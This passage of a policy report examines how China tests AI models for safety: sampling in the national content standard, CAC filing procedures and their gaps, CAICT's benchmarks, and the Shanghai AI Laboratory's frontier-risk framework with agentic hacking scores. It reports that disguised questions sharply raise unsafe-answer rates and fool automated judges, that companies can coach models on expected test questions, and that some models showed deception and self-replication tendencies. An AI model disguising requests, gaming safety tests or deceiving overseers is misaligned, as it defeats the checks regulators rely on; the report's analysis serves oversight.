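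|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 70,000 | 99.9% |

A clean result also can't rule out a low rate of dangerous answers. If 2,000 random prompts produce no dangerous answer, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 670. At that rate, a service that received a million such prompts a day would give about 1,500 dangerous answers.

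If the reports from 2024 are right, large Chinese companies have already prepared enough questions to reach the bottom rows of the table, though marking so many answers by hand would be expensive. The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes random prompts, while people who want help with a weapon reword a request until something works, and one success may be enough. Another 30,000 questions would add little if none concerned weapons, or if all were worded so plainly that the danger was easy to detect.

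Wording greatly affects how safely models answer, even for ordinary content. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four Chinese models, from the Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, on 538 plain Chinese questions and 8,877 disguised versions of them. The models gave unsafe answers to 0.93–3.35% of the plain questions and 11.68–30.05% of the disguised ones. Several of the researchers work for iFlytek, which helped draft the national standard.

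The researchers applied an internal content policy, not the 31 risks, so their figures are only a rough guide to the official test. They suggest that all four models would pass a 90% mark on plain questions but fail it on disguised ones. The standard requires companies to monitor what users type for such attacks, but it doesn't require them to put disguised questions in the question bank, so a company can decide how hard its test will be.

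In the same study, Yang and colleagues compared seven automated judges, the programs that mark answers, on the disguised questions. No judge both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms, and some disguises made all seven miss more unsafe answers. If a disguised question draws an unsafe answer from the model and the judge misses it, the test records that answer as safe. The hand check of 1,000 answers is therefore worth keeping, despite its cost.

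Companies can also prepare for the test. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then test it again, and it doesn't require new questions for the final test. The score is therefore a poor measure of how the model handles questions it hasn't seen, though the approach makes sense for a regulator that mainly wants fewer bad answers. Specialised agencies reportedly help companies prepare for the official test. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, compares them to test-prep services.

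### How dangerous-capability tests differ

A content test measures how a model usually behaves, while a dangerous-capability test measures the most harm a skilled person can get it to do. The two can give opposite results for the same model. A chatbot that refuses every question about viruses would do very well on a content test, but it may still be able to explain how to grow a virus to a user who gets around the refusals. Capability testers therefore have to get past the refusals themselves, or work with a version of the model that its developer hasn't trained to refuse.

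Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe three kinds of capability test that leading developers already use:

- **Knowledge questions** test whether a model knows facts that would be useful for a weapon. They are quick and cheap, but a model can know the facts without being able to guide someone through the practical work.
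- **Agentic tasks** give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps, such as breaking into a simulated network. The testers record how far it gets.
- **Human uplift studies** measure how much better people do with the model than without it, as in the novice test imagined earlier for the clause's "substantial help". They are usually the slowest and most expensive.

A content test would miss much of what the agentic tasks measure because it scores each answer separately. An attack on a network may take hundreds of steps that each look like ordinary system administration.

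Marking the answers also requires expertise. Most people can recognise an insult, but only a virologist can judge whether a laboratory procedure would work. A long, confident answer may be useless to a terrorist, while a short correction to one step could be very dangerous. A 90% pass mark would make no sense for adversarial testing, which looks for the worst answer a model will give. A model fails if testers obtain working instructions even once in 500 attempts.

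Uplift studies have their own sampling problem. Suppose 6 of 20 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, while 2 of another 20 complete it with a search engine. The model appears to triple the success rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A government that wanted to approve a model could therefore keep the study small and truthfully report that it had found no significant effect.

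### What the invented clause could reuse

China would not have to start from nothing.

| Existing part | Use under the clause | What China would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Question banks | A quick first screen for dangerous knowledge | Questions written by specialists and kept from developers |
| Random sampling | Makes it harder for testers to choose easy questions | A separate limit for each dangerous subject |
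| Hand and software marking | Sorting large numbers of answers | Markers who know biology or hacking |
| Refusal checks | Showing that safeguards stop dangerous requests without blocking ordinary science | Determined attempts to get around the safeguards |
| Record checks | Showing when the company tested a model and how | A way to match the tested model to the released one |
| Reassessment after updates | Catching new capabilities after launch | An outside tester and a definition of an important update |

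The standard has nothing equivalent to agentic tasks or uplift studies. To add them, China would need simulated networks, laboratories, volunteers and rules for handling hazardous results. It would also have to widen the scope of the test, because the standard applies to services offered to the public and doesn't mention publishing a model's parameters, which counts as a release under the clause.

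Zhang and colleagues propose building on the existing procedure by requiring a company to pass dangerous-capability tests before it could complete its filing, perhaps using a set that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. The company would also have to say in advance what precautions it would take if a later model crossed a given threshold. The numerical thresholds already in GB/T 45654-2025 limit how often a model writes unwanted content, not what it is able to do. Zhang and colleagues therefore read too much into them when they argue that they show regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability.

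Their broader argument, that a working test routine is useful whatever it currently measures, is stronger. Companies that serve the Chinese public already expect an assessment before launch, and they employ people who write questions, draw samples, mark answers and keep records. Adding a test to that procedure is easier than creating the procedure, which the US federal government would still have to do. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as a compliance obligation, but even that attitude helps here, because a company that holds it will probably run whatever test the CAC adds to the list.

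Companies would also bring habits from the current test to a weapons test, including some bad ones. Coaching a model on the expected questions would be much more harmful there than in a test for rude or unpatriotic answers. An agreement that required only a "national safety test" could also give false reassurance, because Beijing could truthfully report that a model had passed even if the test had no questions about pathogens.

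Official work under way in 2026 would only partly fill the gap. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which affect ordinary users more than national security. Concordia AI describes a 90-page report from a major standards body that maps 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards. If adopted, those standards could eventually bring multistep tasks into official testing.

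Other countries also have little to examine, because companies rarely publish their results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately.

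## Registering a model with the Cyberspace Administration

Companies must show their safety tests to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) when they file a service for public use, even if they never publish the tests. The CAC had accepted 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the latest of its regular notices, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

If the CAC withheld filing numbers from models that failed an agreed test, it would stop only some of them. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and a filing identifies a service much better than it identifies the model behind it.

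### Two filings with different legal bases

A generative AI product usually needs two filings. According to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a lawyers' guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the CAC's provincial office. A product with no generative function, such as a news feed that ranks articles, needs only the algorithm filing.

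The algorithm filing began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 (translated into English in Toner, Creemers and Webster 2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). The rules cover software that ranks search results, picks videos, assigns jobs to delivery workers or generates content. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider must report its name, the type of algorithm and what the service is for, and attach a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. On paper, the regulator checks that the filing is complete and, if it is, must issue a number within 30 working days.

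In January 2023, a second set of rules, on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media), extended this duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind another company's service. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the English text, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

The generative filing has a weaker legal basis. It rests on Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. It doesn't mention a second filing, and the Measures don't forbid a company to launch before it has a filing number. The CAC nevertheless runs the generative filing as a separate procedure under the Measures. The Guangzhou city government's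 guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes it as a filing for "going online" and says that provincial offices pass applications up to the national CAC.

The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. The Interim Measures deal with permits in a separate article, which suggests that the drafters did not consider the filing a permit. Companies treat it as one anyway, since few would risk launching a product that the CAC could suspend. This unwritten rule would be a poor basis for the invented clause, because American officials who read the Measures would find no ban on releasing an unfiled model. China would have to write one.

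The table also includes the lighter procedure for applications. The list of documents for the generative filing and all the durations are rough and come from Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2022 recommendation rules, extended in 2023 | CAC practice under the 2023 Interim Measures | CAC practice under the same Measures |
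| Who needs it | Providers of influential algorithmic services and their technical supporters | Providers that run their own model | Providers whose application calls a model that has already been filed |
| Main documents | Signed commitment, account of security management, self-assessment, text for publication | Application form, self-assessment, blocked keywords, test questions, data-labelling rules | A shorter set that relies on the model's own filing |
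| Who decides | CAC | Provincial office, then national CAC | Provincial office |
| Usual duration | 2 to 5 months or more | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |

### One company's route to a number

A Chinese company that has trained a model and wants to offer it as a chatbot has to file if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Li and Xu's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* takes the definition from the CAC's rules on assessing internet services. It covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streams and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could move people to take part in a particular activity.

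The wording fits social media better than AI, but companies seem to read it broadly enough to cover a writing aid on a phone. IT之家's *苹果 Apple 智能在列，网信部门发布 7 款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported that seven on-device services had completed the filing by July 2026, including Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones.

The trigger is a poor fit for the invented clause because it depends on a service's influence over public opinion, not on what the model can do. A specialist biology model sold to a few drug companies could be much more dangerous than a chatbot for tourists, but it would be much less likely to meet the "social mobilisation" criterion.

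The company next decides which procedure to follow. AppInChina, a firm that sells help with filings, advises in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company needs the full generative filing if it has developed its own model, changed the parameters of someone else's, or put an open-source model on its own servers. Registration is enough if its application only sends requests to a model that another company has filed. The Hangzhou company has trained its own model, so it prepares the full set of documents, most of which are the question banks, keyword lists and test results that the national standard already requires.

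The provincial office in Zhejiang reviews the file first and then sends it to Beijing. Little is public about what officials do with the model during these reviews, beyond the batches of questions described in the 2024 press reports. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider must explain on request where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works, and must give inspectors "necessary" technical help. These powers are broad enough for a serious capability test. For example, an inspector could ask for a version of the model without its refusal training, and the company would struggle to argue that this was unnecessary.

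The wait varies by place. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies one-on-one, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). At the same press conference, which was about making Beijing a model city for the digital economy, they said they had completed filings for 216 models, more than any other place in China and over a quarter of the national total at the time. A local office that advertises how many models it has helped through has a reason to be lenient. The CAC's national office makes the final decision, which limits the effect of any leniency, but it relies on the local office to spot problems first.

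Nobody outside the government knows how many applicants fail, because the CAC's notices give the number of services accepted but not the number of applications refused or withdrawn. The 2022 rules require the regulator to explain a refusal to the applicant, so records of refusals should exist.

Once the company has its number, it must display the number and the model's name prominently in the app or on the product's details page. A hotel chain that later builds a booking assistant on the company's model registers with the office in its own province and displays a number too.

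### How fast the register has grown

The CAC had accepted 64 generative services by December 2023, and 302 a year later. It has since accepted many more.

| Date | Generative services filed | Applications registered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | China Daily |
| August 2024 | 188 | – | China Daily |
| December 2024 | 302 | – | China Daily |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
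| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

All the figures come from the CAC. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 446 new filings and 330 new registrations in 2025. The first ten months of 2026 added 497 filings and 520 registrations. The pace of filings also rose during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 48 in January and February, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 120 in May and June. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported another 124 in July and August, and 133 followed in September and October.

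That last figure works out to about three filings per working day. At that rate, reviewers can read documents and put some questions to a chatbot, but they could not run a laboratory study with hundreds of novices for each filing. Doing so would also be wasteful, since few of the 133 services are likely to have been built on new frontier models.

The same model can also appear in the total more than once. AppInChina's guidance implies that if ten companies each run the same open-source model on their own servers and offer it to the public, there would be ten filings. The register is therefore a poor guide to how many models China would have to test under an agreement. That number is probably small, perhaps a few dozen releases a year from a handful of developers.

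The CAC has shown that it can add categories quickly. Its regulation on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and by the November notice it was already reporting a filed service of this type separately, alongside three on-device ones. Adding a category for frontier models to the register would be no harder, but the test behind it would be difficult.

### What a filing records

Anyone can look up a filed service and its number on the CAC's website and compare them with what the service displays, but the regulator does not release the self-assessment, the test questions or the model's answers. Article 19 of the Interim Measures forbids anyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection from leaking commercial or state secrets or unlawfully passing them to others. An official who sent a company's test results to Washington without a legal basis could be breaking the law, so an agreement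 would have to provide that basis.

| Information | Public | Held by the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the service or model | Yes | Yes |
| Filing number | Yes | Yes |
| Safety self-assessment and test questions | No | Yes |
| Sources of training data | No | Yes, at least on request |
| Exact version of the model | No legal requirement to publish it | No explicit requirement to report it |
| Computing power used in training | No legal requirement to publish it | Not in the regulations; the CAC could ask |
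| Results of dangerous-capability tests | No | Only if the company volunteers them or the CAC asks |

Neither the 2022 rules nor the Interim Measures require a company to identify the exact version of a model, for example by submitting a hash. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one parameter of the model would produce a different string. With a hash on record, the CAC could check whether a company is running the same file that the CAC tested, instead of having only the model's name and trusting the company.

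Putting an existing service on new types of device was enough to bring Apple back to the regulator. In November 2026 the Shanghai office announced that Apple Intelligence had completed a second filing, for use on tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026). It is much less clear whether a developer has to file again when it replaces the model inside an existing service. The 2022 rules give a provider ten working days to report a change in the information it filed, but a company could argue that nothing has changed if the name, purpose and type of algorithm remain the same.

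The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, when the national register held more than 1,100 services. AI companies update their products far more often than that, which suggests that most updates never reach the register, although some companies may have submitted a new model as a new service, and local offices may have dealt with smaller changes informally.

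The regulations also have no provision on computing power, which can help identify the models that need close attention. The generative filing's application form may well include it, and the CAC could request it in an inspection. But because the rules don't require it, neither government could assume that the figure was on file or that companies had measured it the same way.

### Models that can lawfully stay out

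The Interim Measures apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Several kinds of model therefore do not, or may not, need a generative AI filing.

| Case | Legal text | Filing needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Model used only inside a company | Exempt under Article 2 | No |
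| Research model | Exempt under Article 2 | Not until the institution offers it to the public |
| Military model | The Measures cover public services and don't mention the armed forces | No |
| Service offered only abroad | Outside the scope of Article 2 | No |
| Parameters published without a service | The Measures define a provider as someone who provides a service, including through an API | Unclear, probably not |
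| Update to a filed service | Changes to filed information within ten working days; a new assessment for influential new functions | Only in some cases |

The exemption for research makes sense for a regulator whose main concern is what the public reads. A laboratory could not file every experimental model, and most of them are harmless. But the exemption would also let a company train a very capable model and use it internally indefinitely without telling the CAC about it.

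The Measures also omit services offered only abroad, which is a stranger omission from an American point of view. Article 20 covers the opposite case, letting the CAC arrange for other agencies to block foreign services that reach Chinese users. A Chinese company that sold a model only to customers in Singapore and California would fall outside the Measures, although those are the customers an American government would worry about. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data or exports, could still apply. A large company would also hesitate to release a model abroad that the CAC had told it to hold back, even if the Measures did not cover the release. But Washington could not rely on such pressure, because it leaves no public record.

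Open-weight models are the hardest case. The Measures cover a company that offers its model through a programming interface (API) because the company runs the model and generates the answers, which a developer that only uploads its model's parameters does not do. A lawyer could argue that such a developer must file its algorithm as a "technical supporter" under the deep synthesis rules. But the rules define that term as someone who provides technical support for a deep synthesis service, and it is doubtful that this covers a developer that has no dealings with the people who download its model.

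Many developers of open-weight models also run a chatbot in China and file for that. If a developer uploads the parameters in March and the CAC accepts its chatbot in May, the filing has delayed the chatbot by two months but not the release of the model. Chinese companies that put the downloaded model on their own servers for public use would each have to file, but users in other countries wouldn't.

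Registered applications leave a smaller gap in testing. AppInChina notes that an application that lets a filed model search a set of documents often needs only registration, depending on its design and the local office. TC260's risk framework warns about this combination of model and documents. A company could connect a filed model to a large collection of virology papers, and the provincial office might review the result under the lighter registration procedure, relying on a test of the model without the papers.

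### How the CAC enforces the rules

App stores do some of the enforcement. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires them to check whether a service has its assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove it if it breaks the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the Han Kun lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023). The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China. This works well for phone apps, but the duty may not extend to a website that hosts model parameters for download, because such a site is not obviously an "application distribution platform".

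Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file its algorithm and refuses to correct this, or that in a serious case obtains a filing number with false documents, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is negligible for any company able to train a frontier model. The regulator's stronger powers are to cancel the filing and, under the Interim Measures, to order the company to suspend its service. A suspension would badly hurt a developer with tens of millions of Chinese users, but would matter less to one that earns its money abroad or gives its models away.

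The CAC also runs campaigns against AI products that break the rules. Between April and June 2025 it dealt with more than 3,500 products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and closed more than 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The main targets were face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content. The first phase of the 2026 campaign involved over 14,000 products and more than 6 million pieces of content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's July bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

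At the end of June 2026 the register held fewer than 1,600 filed services and registered applications combined. Even if every one of them had broken the rules, more than 12,000 of the products in the 2026 campaign would not have been on the register, assuming the CAC counts products in roughly the same way in both cases. Some were probably small programs that didn't need to be filed or registered. The figures suggest that China has many more AI products than the register lists, and that the CAC also checks products that aren't on it.

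Thousands of small cases are weak evidence of how the CAC would treat a national champion whose most important model had failed a weapons test. The government loses nothing by removing a face-swapping app, whereas holding back a leading model could make a company lose its place in the market and would disappoint ministries that want the industry to grow. The CAC's campaigns have given it practice in finding and removing products, but not in deciding whether to hold back a leading model.

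Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, with a general clause that commits the state to better AI risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* finds no detailed duties for companies in the clause but says it provides a statutory basis for later AI regulations. This would help with the invented clause, because it would give a ban on releasing untested models a stronger legal basis than Article 17 of the Interim Measures does. A comprehensive AI law could go further. The legislature included one in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, and in July 2026 the NDRC spoke of speeding up the work.

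### The filing as a gate for the invented clause

Under the clause, a developer would add the results of the agreed weapons and hacking tests to its generative AI filing. The provincial office would check that the filing was complete, and the national CAC would have a laboratory repeat some of the tests before it issued a registration number. App stores would reject any model without a number. This process would probably work for an ordinary chatbot from a large company.

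To cover the other routes to release, the CAC would have to change several rules. The duty to file would have to depend on what a model can do, or on the computing power used to train it, so that it covers specialist biology models. The definition of release would have to include publishing a model's parameters and offering a service abroad. Each filing would need a hash of the tested model, and a developer that changed the parameters would have to report a new hash and either repeat the tests or explain why the change was too small to matter. These amendments are modest by the standards of Chinese AI regulation, and the CAC has written whole new regulations in less than a year.

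The companies would object most to the change for open-weight models. At present a developer can upload a model on the day it finishes training. Under the amended rules the developer would have to wait for a registration number, which takes two months in Beijing and perhaps six elsewhere, while competitors in other countries released their models. The CAC could shorten the wait by giving frontier models a separate queue with a fixed deadline, so that they no longer compete with a hundred smaller services for reviewers' time.

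None of these amendments would cover a model that is never released. The clause wouldn't require anyone to test it, and the CAC might not know it existed. Such a model could still do harm if someone stole its parameters, or if the company or the army used it to break into other people's networks. To cover it, the two governments would have to make training or internal use trigger the duty to test, but the CAC's two filings begin only once there is a service to file.

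## Testing beyond the legal minimum: CAICT and the research laboratories

Chinese law doesn't require developers to find out whether their models could help someone make a weapon. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law says the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarizes Zhang's view.

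Some Chinese institutions test for more than the law requires. CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, runs a voluntary testing programme that issues certificates. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute in Beijing have tested models for several of the dangers in the invented clause. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest to meeting the clause's requirements because it could screen a model for both biological and hacking risks within weeks. But its tests couldn't establish whether the model gives "substantial" help, and it has no power to stop the model's release.

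### How CAICT evaluates a model

CAICT does policy research, testing and certification, and drafts industry standards. It runs its AI safety tests through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes as part of CAICT. The alliance helps persuade companies to take part.

CAICT publicly invites companies to register their models or products for evaluation, tests them, then issues certificates and publishes some of the results. It scheduled the first batch of 2026 tests for June and July, in five categories. ChinAI highlighted several of the tests, including ones for the safety of coding models, the safety of AI smartphones, the trustworthiness of platforms for building models, and how autonomously an AI can write software. Most of these tests would interest a corporate buyer more than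 a foreign government.

The alliance also published a set of safety commitments in December 2024, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. By January 2026 there were 22, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) (roughly, "Research report on AI safety governance"). In July 2025, 18 companies described what they had done to keep the commitments, giving 43 examples such as red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. CAICT suggests that testing could establish whether such descriptions are true. That would be useful, because companies have a poor record of keeping their promises. Elmgren and colleagues found that by October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories of a similar international pledge, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, had fulfilled it, and that compliance elsewhere was uneven.

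### The safety benchmark since 2024

CAICT released the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and published new ones every quarter for at least a year. The table draws on Ding's newsletters, including ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a review of three Chinese safety benchmarks.

| Round | What CAICT tested | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A broad set of risks, including a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" | First evaluation results |
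| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Seven language models and nine that also handle images, under attacks such as prompt injection | Scores without company names |
| First quarter of 2025 | Hallucination, when a model states something false as fact | Results on hallucination only |
| July 2025 | 15 coding models from three companies | The number of models at each risk rating |
| June–July 2026 | Products in five categories | Web searches in early December 2026 turned up no results |

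CAICT may have given the 2026 results only to the participants, or published them somewhere obscure. Either way, a foreign government would struggle to use them.

CAICT's safety benchmark has grown since its original version, which covered legal and political red lines, data security and social ethics. Version 2.0, from 2025, covers content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks. CAICT's report describes more than a million test items and over 20 methods of attack, which CAICT developed with more than 30 other organisations. The inclusion of frontier risks suggests that CAICT wants to cover dangerous capabilities, but the report gives no results for weapons or loss of control. In mid-2025 Ding thought that the benchmark had narrowed from a broad safety test to little more than hallucination, but withdrew that judgement in 2026 because it had overlooked the tests of coding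 models.

The only results it gives are for hallucination. Every language model that CAICT tested hallucinated in more than 10% of its outputs, and every multimodal model in more than 30%. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation and commentary, reports that the published comparison covered 15 models. These figures matter to a hospital that wants to buy a chatbot, but they could be misleading as evidence for the clause, because a model that invents laboratory steps is less useful to a terrorist than an accurate one.

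### Fifteen coding models and DeepSeek R1

The July 2025 round came closest to the cyber half of the clause. CAICT tested two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family.

| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT's test set for coding models, which it probably used for these ratings, has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The testers turned code fragments from real open-source projects into risky samples, then applied 13 attack methods to produce malicious instructions for the model. The items cover 14 kinds of ordinary programming work, so a dangerous request can look routine.

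Neither CAICT's report nor Ding's summary gives the cutoff scores between ratings, so readers can't tell how close a medium-risk model came to being rated high risk. The published totals show that only four models were rated better than medium risk. Even if all four were Alibaba's, at least five of its nine models were rated medium or high risk. No similar deduction is possible for DeepSeek or Zhipu.

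As CAICT describes it, the test measures whether a model complies with malicious requests, not whether the resulting code would get past a network's defenses. A weak model that readily writes useless malware could therefore score worse than a strong model that usually refuses but writes working malware when tricked, though the clause is mainly about the strong model.

CAICT also tested the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, together with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. ChinAI reports that 6% of these reasoning passages touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a "new type of content security risk". A model asked about weapons might likewise set out half the procedure in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer, so the testers under the clause would have to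 assess both.

CAICT also found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful output three times as often (a 200% increase) when testers tried to lure it into bad behaviour. Outsiders can learn little from this anonymous result, because the rate could have risen from 1% to 3%, which is a modest problem, or from 20% to 60%, which would mean the safeguards had practically collapsed.

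### CAICT as a verifier

CAICT's programme could help the Chinese government implement an agreement, but it would be much less useful to Washington for verification, at least in its present form.

One reason is that entry is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad rating can stay away or submit a safer product than its most capable one. The two high-risk ratings show that CAICT does find fault, but all three companies in that round publish the parameters of many of their models, so CAICT could have tested those models even if the companies had not registered. It would need a company's cooperation to test a closed or unreleased model.

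Anonymity probably helps CAICT recruit companies, which have little reason to volunteer for tests that could embarrass them publicly. But it removes the easiest check on CAICT. If CAICT named an open-weight model and published its score, an American laboratory could download the same model and repeat the test. Without the name, nobody abroad can tell how strict CAICT was.

CAICT's independence is also limited. It belongs to MIIT, the ministry responsible for the AI industry's growth. According to ChinAI, the four people who wrote its governance report have ties to CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for guidance and support. None of this proves that CAICT distorts its results, and a tester has to talk to developers to do its job well. But American officials would hesitate to accept a certificate from an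 institute with so many reasons to want Chinese companies to do well.

And CAICT can't stop a release. A company can keep selling a high-risk model unless the CAC intervenes.

CAICT's advantage is that it has kept its testing going. When Ding checked the other two benchmarks in mid-2025, one had last tested new models in January 2024 and the other had not changed since December 2023. A testing agreement would need an institution that runs the same procedure month after month and whose engineers can get answers to technical questions from Alibaba or DeepSeek. CAICT has had more practice at this than any other Chinese body outside the CAC's own system.

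CAICT's report describes the means of identifying and testing AI risks as seriously inadequate. It says that China's industry has no authoritative, unified test system and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. If CAICT is right, an agreement that only required "testing by a recognised institution" would leave each government free to choose the institution with the easiest test.

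### The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done the most detailed Chinese work on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it joined Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, in publishing a framework for managing frontier risks, and tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) covers seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

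The framework sets two limits for each risk. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a model that crosses it should not be developed further or deployed until its developer has reduced the risk. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The researchers set these lines by considering who might misuse the model, in what setting, and what capabilities the model would need.

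No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and a few reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

Elmgren and colleagues call this work a significant step forward, though they consider Chinese evaluation far less developed than American or British evaluation. The laboratory ran many of its tests on Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so foreign researchers can more easily follow the methods and rerun the public parts.

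#### Hacking tests

The 2025 report used two hacking tests. In the first, an AI agent got a computer with standard security tools and had to break into a target to find a hidden piece of text, or "flag". The 40 tasks came from professional competitions. DeepSeek R1 did best, solving 25%. Most models solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes.

The second test, PACEbench, is closer to a real attack because some machines on the network have no known weakness and some targets have firewalls. The laboratory suggested an early warning when a model's safety score falls below 0.6 on the first test or 0.5 on the second, which appears to mean success rates above 40% and 50%. The best PACEbench result was about 42%, so no model reached the warning level on that test. Even so, the researchers wrote that they could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed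 the yellow line.

The laboratory then made PACEbench harder. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used 32 simulated environments and gave each model five attempts at every challenge. WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, is a co-author. The table gives rounded scores for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Single targets | Mixed networks | Chains of targets | Behind firewalls | Weighted total |
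|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 13% | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 37% | 7% | 33% | 28% |
| Qwen3-max | 35% | 26% | 13% | 0% | 19% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35% | 26% | 7% | 0% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41% | 21% | 7% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 16% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35% | 5% | 0% | 33% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 24% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

No model completed the hardest chain, in which an agent had to break into one network and use it to reach a second. Some got into the first machine and then lost track of the goal.

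Liu and colleagues write in their report that no model succeeded in any of the three firewall challenges, but the firewall column of their table gives three models a score of one third. This discrepancy is minor in a research paper, but in an official result it could decide whether a model may go on sale, and the other government would want to see the logs.

The scores are also out of date, because the laboratory stopped adding models on 31 January 2026. It cites an estimate by METR, an American evaluator, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. At that rate, agents in December 2026 could handle tasks about three times as long as agents could in January. The failures in the table are therefore no evidence that current models would fail.

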